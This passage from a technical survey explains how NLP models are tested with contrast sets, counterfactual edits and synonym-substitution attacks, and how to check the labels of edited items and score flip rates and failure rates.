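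where y′ is the correct label of x′, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest distance that still counts as close. A contrast set is any sample from this set, and usually most of its labels differ from that of x. In practice, Gardner and colleagues don't calculate d or choose a value for ε. They rely on experts to judge which changes are small but meaningful.

Their procedure has four steps:

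1. List the phenomena that the dataset should test. For a dataset of parsed sentences, one might be which word a prepositional phrase belongs to.
2. Draw source items from the ordinary test set, so that the edited items stay close to the text that the dataset covers.
3. Edit each source item by hand to target a phenomenon on the list, and record the new correct label.
4. Run the models only after the editing is finished.

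The last step distinguishes contrast sets from searches for the worst edit. Gardner and colleagues argue that editors who see a model's answers will drift towards edits that target that model's particular mistakes, which makes the test less informative about other models. They do allow editors to test a model on a few trial edits to find out which phenomena are worth their time.

They also recommend that the dataset's creators do the editing, because they know best what it should test. Some datasets weren't designed to test particular phenomena. BoolQ, for instance, consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, so its editors had no list of phenomena to work from.

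For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items would take 17 to 50 hours. But three people spent about 70 hours on 588 film reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review. Parsed sentences took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few allowed a natural edit and the editor had to redo part of the grammatical annotation.

#### An example: DROP

DROP is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages on wars, census results and American football games. It was designed to test whether a model can combine, sort and count facts, but the crowd workers who wrote the questions left patterns that make some of them easy. The most common answer to a "How many" question is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage.

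Gardner and colleagues edited DROP in three ways:

- They added reasoning steps. Football questions often needed several already, such as finding two touchdowns and subtracting their distances, so they gave questions about other passages similar steps.
- They reversed part of a question, for example from "shortest" to "longest", or changed what it asked for, as from "How many countries" to "Which countries".
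- They reordered events by changing the order in the question, the order in the passage or the dates.

Some of these edits leave the correct label unchanged. Suppose a passage describes a siege in March and then a treaty in June, and the question asks which came first. If the editor moves the treaty to the start of the passage but keeps the dates, the answer is still the siege. If she keeps the order but swaps the dates, the answer becomes the treaty. A model that always picks the event mentioned first gets the original right and both edited versions wrong. It is over-sensitive because it changes its answer when only the order changes, and over-stable because it keeps its answer when the dates are swapped.

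MTMSN, a model built on BERT for this dataset, scored an F1 of 79.9 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited items. In a sample of 100 edits, its F1 was 67.5 on those that added reasoning steps, 53.2 on those that reversed the question and 47.3 on those that reordered events. The low score on reordered events suggests that the model relied heavily on the order of the text. If harder questions were the main cause of the fall, the added reasoning steps should have lowered the score most, but those edits had the highest F1 of the three.

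#### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model on each that was at or near the best available at the time:

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reasoning about numbers and events in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| UD English | Attaching prepositional phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 |
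| NLVR2 | Judging a sentence about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | Working out whom or what a word refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 |
| MATRES | Ordering two events in time | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 |
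| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 |

The datasets use different measures, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Gardner and colleagues also report contrast consistency, a stricter score that counts a set as correct only if the model gets every item in it right.

A fall could also mean that the edited items are harder or contain mistakes, so the researchers tested themselves on items that their colleagues had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. The models' scores fell much further on the first three. On Quoref, the researchers' scores fell nearly half as much as the model's, so harder or flawed items may explain a good part of the model's fall. The researchers didn't test themselves on DROP or MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell most.

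The parsing result is a clear case of over-stability. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 64.7% and 46.0% on the two sets of sentences separately but got both sentences right in only 17.3% of such pairs, so it got exactly one right in about 76% of them. Since each sentence had only two plausible attachments, it must usually have chosen the same one both times. A parser of this design had scored 95.7% on a standard collection of parsed English.

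A model that fails a contrast set has the decision boundary wrong near the source item. Passing is weaker evidence that the model has the boundary right, because a few edits leave most nearby inputs untested.

### Revisions by crowd workers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave crowd workers the job that Gardner and colleagues later reserved for experts. They sampled 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, leaving out the longest fifth, and asked two workers to revise each one so that the opposite label applied, keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam.

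The workers found many ways to reverse an opinion. Some replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars". Others put "realistic" in sarcastic quotation marks, or turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic". When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 26%, and by 16% for the longest reviews. One revision is therefore a small sample of the edits that could change the label, especially for a long text.

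Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on about 19,000 original reviews and tested them on 488 originals and their revisions. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Classifier | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve Bayes (word counts) | 84.3 | 42.8 |
| Support vector machine (word counts) | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| ELMo with LSTM | 86.5 | 64.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | 86.3 | 68.0 |
| BERT | 93.2 | 88.3 |

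The simple classifiers had learned to treat "romantic" as a favourable sign and "horror" as an unfavourable one. The workers had no reason to edit a film's genre, so these words stayed in the revised reviews, where they pointed to the wrong label. Training on more original reviews did not always help. When the training set grew from 1,707 original reviews to 19,000, naïve Bayes's accuracy rose from 74.9% to 84.3% on the originals but fell from 47.3% to 42.8% on the revisions.

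Gardner and colleagues later had experts revise the same 488 test reviews, and used the same BERT set-up. BERT's score fell by 9.6 points on the experts' versions and 4.9 on the crowd's. The two BERT models scored slightly differently on the originals, so the comparison isn't exact, but the experts' edits appear to have been harder.

#### Revising one sentence of a pair

Kaushik and colleagues also collected revisions of SNLI, where each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. Some workers rewrote only the hypothesis, and others only the premise. In both cases, they wrote one version for each of the two labels the original did not have. For example, the premise that a girl "has a tennis ball in her left pocket" supports the hypothesis that she has a ball in her pocket. If the premise is revised to say only that she has a tennis ball, the hypothesis may or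 may not be true.

Three other workers checked the label of each new pair. The researchers settled any disagreements themselves and discarded about 9% of the data. The whole project, including the film reviews, cost $10,778.

They tested BERT and a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, after training both on about 500,000 original pairs:

| Classifier | Original pairs | Premise revised | Hypothesis revised |
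|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, both sentences | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| Bi-LSTM, hypothesis only | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% |

The 15.4% accuracy is almost exactly what complete over-stability would produce. A classifier given only the hypothesis must repeat its old answer when the premise changes. For the 69% of originals that it classified correctly, that answer is wrong for both revisions. For the other 31%, it is right for one of the two revisions, so the expected accuracy is 31 ÷ 2, or 15.5%.

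When the workers rewrote the hypothesis, the same classifier scored 53.2%, well above the 34.6% it would have got by always choosing the most common label. It still couldn't see the premise, so the new hypotheses must have contained cues to their labels, as the old ones did. Editors can introduce new shortcuts while removing old ones. Revising the premise instead avoids this problem for the hypothesis, because the same hypothesis then appears with all three labels. BERT's fall from 90.4% to 54.3% is therefore the better measure of how much it relied on the hypothesis alone.

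### Why these edits are harder to automate

A program can swap two letters in a review without understanding it, and if the swap is harmless, the old label still applies. An edit that changes the correct label requires a new one, which simple rules do not reliably supply. Inserting "not" reverses "The film was good", but "The film was not only good" is still praise. As Gardner and colleagues point out, an automatic method for editing an item so that its correct label changes usually needs a model that can already do the task, and if such a model existed, there would be less need for the test.

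Grammar rules can transform some sentences, but Lin (2025) notes in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* that an earlier grammar-based system could transform only 19.7% of SNLI items.

#### Writing the text from known facts

One solution is to generate the whole passage from a known set of facts. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) does this with reports of invented football matches. The program first generates the events of a match, such as who scored and from what distance. It then selects a question and uses templates to turn the events into six sentences. Because it has a record of every event, it can compute how an edit affects the answer.

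In one report, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scored from 23. The answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Naomi Daniel. If the program changes "curled in" to "almost curled in", Daniel didn't score and the answer becomes Amanda Collins. It can change the answer the same way with "couldn't curl in", "was prevented from curling in", "lacked the nerve to curl in" and similar phrases. These edits leave the name, the distance and most of the sentence in place.

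The models had learned to answer questions from other datasets, so they might have failed simply because football reports were unfamiliar. To separate this from a failure to understand the edit, Schlegel and colleagues made three versions of each report:

- the original, in which Daniel scores
- the altered version, in which she almost scores
- a control version without her sentence, which has the same correct answer as the altered one.

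The DICE score takes the items on which the model gets both the original and the control right, and measures the share of them on which it also gets the altered version right.

The evaluation covered 12 models, each trained on four datasets in turn. The average DICE score was 19% and the best was 40%, while random guessing scored 5%. People answered 87% of a sample of altered reports correctly. When a model got the original and control right but the altered version wrong, it gave the original answer 82% of the time. Most of these errors therefore came from over-stability rather than confusion caused by an unfamiliar phrase.

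The training data may explain why. Phrases such as "almost" appeared in 5% to 22% of the training passages, depending on the dataset. Schlegel and colleagues examined 647 questions where such a phrase stood near the answer, and it changed the answer in only one. A model could therefore ignore these phrases throughout training with almost no loss of accuracy. A BERT model trained on the generated reports scored 98%, so the skill can be learned, although some of that score came from regularities in the templates.

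#### Asking a language model to write the edit

Language models can edit ordinary text, so templates are not needed. Lin asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to revise each of 1,500 SNLI hypotheses twice, once to fit each of the other two labels. The model wrote the 3,000 items in 90 minutes. ELECTRA-small, a compact classifier, scored 89.0% on the ordinary test and 83.2% on these items.

That fall of 5.8 points is much smaller than the 16.1 points BERT lost on hypotheses that crowd workers had revised. The classifiers differ, but the instructions may also have made Lin's items easier. According to the prompt, a contradiction "must be obvious and leave no room for ambiguity". The label of an obvious contradiction is more likely to be correct, but the item is further from the boundary that a contrast set should test.

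Lin checked 10% of the items by hand and judged them reliable enough to skip any automatic check of the rest. Using another language model for that check would be risky. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, models asked to choose the better sentence in each pair found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended label most human judges had not supported, while a single human judge found 47%.

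Other systems revise a text repeatedly until a classifier changes its answer. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present one called iFlip, which works in a loop:

1. A language model edits the text to fit a target label.
2. The classifier under study labels the result.
3. If the classifier gives the target label, the loop stops. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced it, or a written critique.

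With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and BERT as the classifier, the best versions of iFlip changed BERT's answer on 100% of film reviews, compared with 92% for a method that prompted the same editor only once. The rates were 97.5% and 42% for news articles, 59% and 40% for SNLI premises, and 68% and 53% for SNLI hypotheses.

These flips are changes in BERT's answer, and the correct label may not change with it. The "every minute" model still answers "favourable" when "enjoyed" becomes "regretted". A tester wants to find this kind of over-stability, but iFlip would count the edit as a failure and keep revising. It might stop at "I enjoyed the whole film", which is still favourable but makes the model answer "unfavourable".

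A tester can't use iFlip's output to look for over-stability in the same classifier, because the loop keeps revising until the classifier gives the target label. She could use it to test other models once someone has established the correct labels. The labels seem less reliable for some tasks than for others. Training on iFlip's film reviews improved a classifier's performance on human-written revisions almost as much as training on revisions written by people did, but training on its SNLI premises did not help.

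### Translations that should differ

A translation has no single correct wording, but a tester can require that two sentences with different meanings get different translations. Gupta, He and colleagues turned this requirement into a test called PatInv in their 2020 paper *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*. The test is named for translations that stay the same when they should change.

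PatInv replaces one word of a sentence with another that fits the context but means something different, or removes a word or phrase. It discards edits that change the grammatical structure and replacements that a thesaurus lists as synonyms. It then translates both sentences and reports the pair if the translations are identical.

Gupta and colleagues started from 200 sentences in CNN news articles and translated them into Hindi and Chinese. They found 308 wrong translations from Google Translate and 223 from Bing. In one case, the edit changed "emerged" to "died" in a sentence about car manufacturing that included "The South has emerged as a hub". Google gave both sentences the same Chinese translation, which meant the South had become a hub.

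On average, about 57% of the reported pairs contained a real error. Some of the false alarms came from edits that hardly changed the meaning, such as changing "take us closer" to "allow us closer". Others came from edits that made the sentence ungrammatical, where the translator's output was a reasonable correction. For instance, when PatInv removed "months" from "Three months later", the translation still referred to three months. A stricter filter removed every false alarm but left only 28 reported pairs.

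The test also misses many errors, because a translator passes if the two translations differ in any way. One that translated "died" as "grew" would pass if it had translated "emerged" as anything other than "grew". Word replacement produced about 24,000 sentences, and Google's Chinese translation matched that of the original sentence in only 303 cases, 182 of which contained a real error.

Most other tests of translation software look for unwanted differences. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) classifies five methods by how they compare translations, and lists PatInv under "unequivalence comparison". Gupta and colleagues ran PatInv on English-to-Chinese translation alongside two tools that expect similar sentences to have similar translations. Together, those two tools found only about 8% of the wrong translations that PatInv found.

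## Checking what the correct answer is after each edit

If the tester is wrong about the correct label of an edited item, a robustness test can count a correct answer as a failure. The same edit can preserve the label in one task and change it in another, so the tester cannot tell from the wording of the edit alone whether the label changes.

### How the task decides

Suppose a tester takes the review "I saw this film in Boston last week and enjoyed every minute" and changes "Boston" to "Denver". The correct label stays the same if the task is to decide whether the reviewer liked the film, but it changes if the task is to name the city where the reviewer saw it. The same edit therefore calls for an invariance test in the first task and a label-changing test in the second.

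The duplicate-question tests in CheckList show that even within one task, the effect can depend on where the tester makes the edit. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in both questions, they needed an invariance test, but when they changed it in only one, they needed a label-changing test:

| Edit | Correct label | BERT's failures | RoBERTa's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the name in both questions | Stays the same | 11.8% | 9.4% |
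| Change the name in one question | Becomes "not duplicates" | 35.1% | 30.1% |

Changing a name in one of two duplicate questions usually means they are no longer duplicates, but there are exceptions. If the edit replaces "Mark Twain" with "Samuel Clemens", the questions are still duplicates because both names refer to the same man.

Testers often check whether an edit preserves the meaning, but this is only a rough guide to whether it preserves the label. The change from "Boston" to "Denver" alters the meaning but not the sentiment. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the opposite, in which changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespearean English.

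### When people disagree about what should matter

People sometimes understand an edit and still disagree about what the model should do. Cho and colleagues' catalogue of test rules includes two about capital letters in sentiment analysis. Under one, reversing the case of every letter should make no difference, so "The food was cold" and "tHE FOOD WAS COLD" should get the same score. Under the other, capitalizing all the letters in nouns and adjectives should strengthen the sentiment, so "The FOOD was COLD" should get a more negative score.

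A model that treats capitals as emphasis is likely to fail the first rule, and a model that ignores them fails the second. Both rules are defensible. Many readers take capitals as shouting, but some customers type everything in capitals out of habit, and a company might not want to rate their complaints as angrier. When Cho and colleagues tested the second rule, the models failed it 21% of the time, but those failures are faults only if capitals should count as emphasis.

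People may disagree about whether an edit should change the answer because they disagree about what the model is for. Reading the text more carefully won't settle this. The tester can decide in advance whether the answer should change and publish that decision with the results. She can also ask people to score both versions separately, and use her rule only if their scores support it. If the scorers disagree, she can still report how often the model's output changes, without calling the changes failures.

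### How wrong labels affect each kind of test

In an invariance test, an edit may accidentally change the correct answer. The program TextFooler searches for synonym substitutions that change a model's answer. Morris and colleagues found that it had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the original as favourable and the edited version as unfavourable. The test counts this as a failure, but many readers would give the same two answers.

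In a label-changing test, an edit can miss the part of the text that decides the label. Suppose a program replaces a word with its antonym to reverse the sentiment of a review. It might change "hot" to "cold" in "I saw this film on a hot day and enjoyed every minute". A good model still labels the review "favourable", and the test wrongly counts the model as over-stable.

Wrong labels can also hide a model's errors, so correcting the labels can raise its failure rate as well as lower it. A model that still rated the "baffling" and "sappy" film favourably would pass the invariance test, and a model that switched to "unfavourable" because of the cold day would pass the label-changing test.

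### How many synonym substitutions are valid?

Many programs that replace words with synonyms pick the wrong one because they ignore the sense in which a word is used. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a large dictionary database, lists "commend" as a synonym for one sense of "recommend" and "urge" for another. Only "commend" fits here, but a program that pools the synonyms for all senses may use "urge".

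Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions that one such program had made in successful attacks on a news classifier. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense. They used software to identify the senses, so these figures include some errors. Whether a word with the wrong sense changes the correct answer also depends on the task. This classifier sorted articles into world news, sports, business and technology, and an ill-fitting synonym can make a sports report read badly without turning it into business news.

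Morris and colleagues showed human judges the original and edited texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They set 4 as the passing mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of another program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

They then made TextFooler stricter. It could now use a substitute only if the word scored as very close in meaning to the original, and the whole sentence had to pass a similar test and a grammar check. The judges' average ratings rose to about 4 on all three datasets they rated. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. Some of the lost attacks were probably valid, because a strict limit also rejects good substitutes that score low.

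Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give a much harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They asked crowd workers to judge individual word substitutions made by four programs, showing each word with some of the surrounding text. The workers accepted 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and between 3% and 13% of those made by the other three.

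An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every substitution was valid. They estimated the chance that an attack with i substitutions is valid as pⁱ, where p is the share of substitutions that are valid. For TextFooler, p was 24%, so if an attack changes three words, the chance that all three substitutions are valid is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Averaging over the real attacks, they estimated that 96% to 99% did not preserve the meaning.

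This calculation assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. If good substitutions tend to occur in the same texts, more attacks are valid than the formula suggests. Hauser and colleagues think the formula, if anything, overestimates how many attacks are valid, because readers who see several odd words are less likely to accept any of them. Either way, the estimate measures how often the meaning changes, and the correct label must change less often.

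Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, came closer to measuring the label itself. They ran several attack programs on five language tasks and had five people label each surviving example. They kept an example only if at least four of the five people agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

They report that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. However, annotators never saw most of those examples, because an automatic filter had already removed 60% to 80% of the total, largely for failing to fool other models or changing too many words. Of the examples that people labeled, about 30% to 40% produced too little agreement, and another 20% to 30% received a new label. That leaves 30% to 50% valid, which is still a poor result for edits meant to preserve the label.

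Not all invariance tests have this problem. Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph and checked 100 of the resulting failures by hand. They found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question. They had designed each added sentence to be about something else, whereas a program that substitutes synonyms changes words that may decide the label.

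### Edits that were supposed to change the answer

Edits that a program makes to change the correct answer also need checking. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) searched for changes to a question that should have made it unanswerable but left a BERT model more confident in its old answer. The model correctly answered "San Mateo" when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after a Spanish attack. With "Robert Oppenheimer" in place of "Fort Caroline", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 98% to 99%.

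The program replaced either names with other names of the same type or words with others of the same part of speech. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind:

| Result of the edit | Names replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: the question needs a different answer or has none | 84% | 51% |
| The old answer is still correct | 5% | 15% |
| The question makes no sense | 5% | 24% |
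| The grammar is broken | 6% | 10% |

The only items certain to penalise a good model are those whose old answer is still correct. In one, the program changed "annual" to "every year" in a question about fees, which should not change the answer. Questions such as "Who built the monks?" are less clear, because a model could reasonably reply that there is no answer or guess what the questioner meant. A tester should leave these out.

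Replacing names was safer because a question about a different person or place usually needs a different answer. A random verb or adjective may be a near-synonym of the old one, or may not fit the sentence. The fault that Welbl and colleagues found is still real. With a large search, replacing words succeeded on up to 95% of the questions, so if only 51% of those attacks were valid, the model failed on nearly half of the questions.

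### False alarms across 36 kinds of test

The studies above each examine one or two kinds of edit, while Cho and colleagues examined many. They collected 191 rules for 24 language tasks from 44 papers that they found among 1,024. They implemented 36 of these rules and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, sentiment analysis, and relation extraction (naming the relation between two people or things in a text).

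The researchers tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on samples of 1,000 items from each task's dataset. Simple programs made edits such as typos, while Hermes 2 made more complex ones, such as paraphrases. The average failure rate across all 561,267 tests was 18%, but the rate for individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%. The rate also varied by task, from 12% for answering questions to 32% for relation extraction, and by model, from 14% for GPT-4 to 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2.

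Of the more than 900 failures that the researchers inspected by hand, 38% were false alarms, with three main causes:

- The edit changed the text too much or too little. This was the most common cause. One typo turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a reader might not understand.
- The program that compared two free-text answers misjudged them. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because it did not recognise two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as equivalent.
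- More than one answer was correct. Asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model could say "son" one time and "successor" the next. Cases like this made up 24% of the false alarms in relation extraction.

Only the first of these is a mistake about the label. The others come from comparing free-text outputs, and they caused little or no trouble in sentiment analysis and natural language inference, where the outputs are scores or fixed labels. Terragni, one of the researchers, notes that the similarity score in effect becomes part of the standard the test uses to judge the model.

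High false-alarm rates are not new. In the earlier studies of language software that Cho and colleagues reviewed, they ranged from zero to 57%.

Repeating failed tests to remove false alarms can make matters worse. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests another nine times. Of the failures they had judged to be real faults, 21% occurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. If an edit has changed the correct answer, a good model will change its answer every time. A tester who kept only the most repeatable failures would therefore keep a larger share of the bad edits than of the real faults.

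The failure rate was 18%, and 62% of the inspected failures were real, so about 11% of the tests probably found a real fault. This figure is rough because the researchers inspected up to three failures for each combination of rule, task and model, so rare kinds of failure counted as much as common ones. They inspected only failures, so we can't tell from the sample how many faults went unnoticed because of a wrong label.

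### How to check the labels

A sound check has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the edited items, including items that the model passed.
2. Ask several people to do the task on each edited item, without showing them the source item, the old label or the model's answer.
3. Let them answer "unclear".
4. Reject items that they find unclear or cannot agree on.
5. Report how often they agreed, how many items were rejected, and how many of the rest had a different label from the one the test assumed.

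If the tester doesn't know the source item's label, people have to label that item too, preferably in a separate session. It also helps to mix some unedited items with known labels into the sample, because people sometimes disagree with the official label even without an edit, and the tester should not blame the edit for that.

Asking people to do the task avoids a problem with asking them whether two texts are similar. Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both warn that people may call two long texts "similar" because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. Hiding the old label keeps people from simply accepting it, and hiding the source item keeps them from using it to decipher garbled text, as people probably did in the check of Brittlebench.

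Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, show how much a filter can change a result, and why the filter needs checking too. In one test, they deleted the word that most influenced a small sentiment classifier, which appeared to make it fail on 17.57% of items. The figure fell to 1.71% after software removed edits that seemed to change the meaning or read unnaturally.

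Chen and Besenk then asked people to check a sample of edits from all their methods. The annotators judged that 94.7% of the edits accepted by the meaning filter preserved the label. This figure may be too high, because the annotators saw the original label and were asked whether the edit preserved it. One of the paper's example edits changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". It scores well above the filter's minimum for similar meaning, but someone who saw only the edited sentence might well call it unfavourable.

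The filter also rejected many edits that people thought preserved the label, so some of the fall from 17.57% to 1.71% came from removing valid tests. The fluency filter contributed to the fall too, and an ungrammatical review can still express a clear opinion.

The check in *Adversarial GLUE* was stronger in several ways. Annotators had to label 20 practice examples with at least 85% accuracy before they could start. They then labelled the edited items themselves, and the researchers rejected items on which fewer than four out of five agreed.

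Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who guess between two equally common labels will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance. If people agree on 75% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

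For the film reviews in *Adversarial GLUE*, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.26 before the researchers rejected any items and 0.52 afterwards. Some rise was inevitable because they had removed the items that people disagreed about. The earlier figure better indicates how many ambiguous items the attack programs produced, so a tester should report both.

### Correcting the failure rate

Having several people label every item would remove much of the advantage of automatic tests. A tester can instead use a sample to estimate how often the assumed label is right, and then work out how much the errors could have affected the result. Let

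- v be the share of edited items that have the assumed label
- f be the failure rate on those items, which is what the tester wants to know
- g be the rate at which the test reports a failure on the other items.

The observed failure rate is then

R = v·f + (1 − v)·g.

A perfect model never fails on the correctly labelled items, so f = 0. On the mislabelled items, it gives the right answer and the test marks it wrong, so g = 1. Its observed failure rate is therefore 1 − v. It appears to fail 10% of the time if 90% of the assumed labels are right, and 25% of the time if only 75% are.

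Wrong labels can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose v = 0.75 in an invariance test, and compare the perfect model with two others:

| Model | f | g | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Sometimes changes its answer wrongly and misses some real changes | 10% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The perfect model ranks last because it is the only one that always gives the new correct answer when an edit accidentally changes it. As models improve, g tends to rise, so wrong labels distort comparisons between good models the most.

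Rearranging the formula gives the true failure rate:

f = (R − (1 − v)·g) / v.

A tester who knows v but not g can find the range of f by trying g = 1 and g = 0. Suppose the observed failure rate is 18% and v is 0.90. If g = 1, then f is (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or about 9%. If g = 0, then f is 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 20%. To narrow this range, she can estimate g by running the model on the items in her sample whose assumed labels were wrong and calculating the share counted as failures.

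The estimate of v is also less certain when the sample is small. If people check 100 items and find 90 with the assumed label, the true value of v could easily be between about 0.84 and 0.96. A perfect model would then appear to fail on between 4% and 16% of items.

The tester also has to estimate v from the same kind of items that produced the failure rate. Inspecting only the failures, as Cho and colleagues did, shows what share of them are real but does not give v. If a program searches for the worst edit to each item, the sample used to estimate v has to come from the edits it finally chose. Suppose each item has twenty allowed edits, one of which changes the correct label. If the tester picks edits at random, v is 0.95 and a perfect model appears to fail 5% of the time. If a program searches all twenty for an edit that changes the model's answer, it finds the label-changing one on every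 item, and the perfect model appears to fail 100% of the time.

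## Scoring the tests and reading the result

A model can look robust or fragile on the same answers, depending on how the tester scores them. Testers commonly use five scores. As before, x is the source item, x′ is the edited version, f is the model's answer and O is the correct label.

| Score | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of items with f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Whether either answer is right |
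| Accuracy on edited items | A′ = share of items with f(x′) = O(x′) | Whether the model got the source item right |
| Change in accuracy | A′ − A, where A is the accuracy on source items | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Worst-case accuracy | Share of source items with f(z) = O(z) for every version z, where all versions have the same correct label | How many versions went wrong |
| Contrast consistency | Share of contrast sets with f(z) = O(z) for every item z in the set | How many items in the set went wrong |

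Worst-case accuracy and contrast consistency apply the same calculation to different kinds of edits. If a model gives the same answer to every input, its worst-case accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy, because no rewording can change its answer. Its contrast consistency is zero if every contrast set contains at least two different correct labels.

Accuracy on edited items can favour the worse of two models. Suppose there are two labels, every edit reverses the correct one, and a model never changes its answer. The model is then right on an edited item exactly when it was wrong on the source item, so its accuracy on edited items (A′) is 1 − A, where A is its accuracy on source items. It scores 40% on the edited items if it got 60% of the source items right, but 8% if it got 92% right. A tester should therefore report A alongside A′, or score only the edited items whose source items the model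 answered correctly.

### What counts as a flip

Researchers define "flip" differently. Under the definition above, any change of answer is a flip. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, count only changes between right and wrong, in either direction. Han and colleagues count only changes from right to wrong.

These choices make a large difference. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. They graded each answer on the factual benchmarks as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They then compared the grade for the original question with the most common grade across all its versions. For the small model Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their percentages correspond to these counts:

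| What counts as a flip | Questions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of grade | 89 of 385 | 23.1% |
| A change between correct and not correct | 44 of 385 | 11.4% |
| A change from correct to not correct | 22 of 385 | 5.7% |
| The same change, as a share of questions first answered correctly | 22 of 65 | 33.8% |

A flip rate of 6% in one study and 34% in another could therefore describe the same behaviour.

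A flip rate also needs a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer on 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the flips are not evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

The comparison edit should be about the same size as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

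Flip rate also misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the model still answers "yes". Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by about 39%. This shift was systematic, but the model was usually too confident for it to change the answer. Measuring such shifts requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial systems don't provide.

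### How gains and losses cancel out

Suppose an edit turns g wrong answers into right ones and l right answers into wrong ones, out of N items. Then

- the change in accuracy is (g − l) / N
- the share of items whose correctness changes is (g + l) / N.

If g and l are equal, accuracy stays the same no matter how many answers change. In the TruthfulQA example, Qwen3 1.7B lost 22 correct answers and gained 22, so its accuracy was 16.9% both times.

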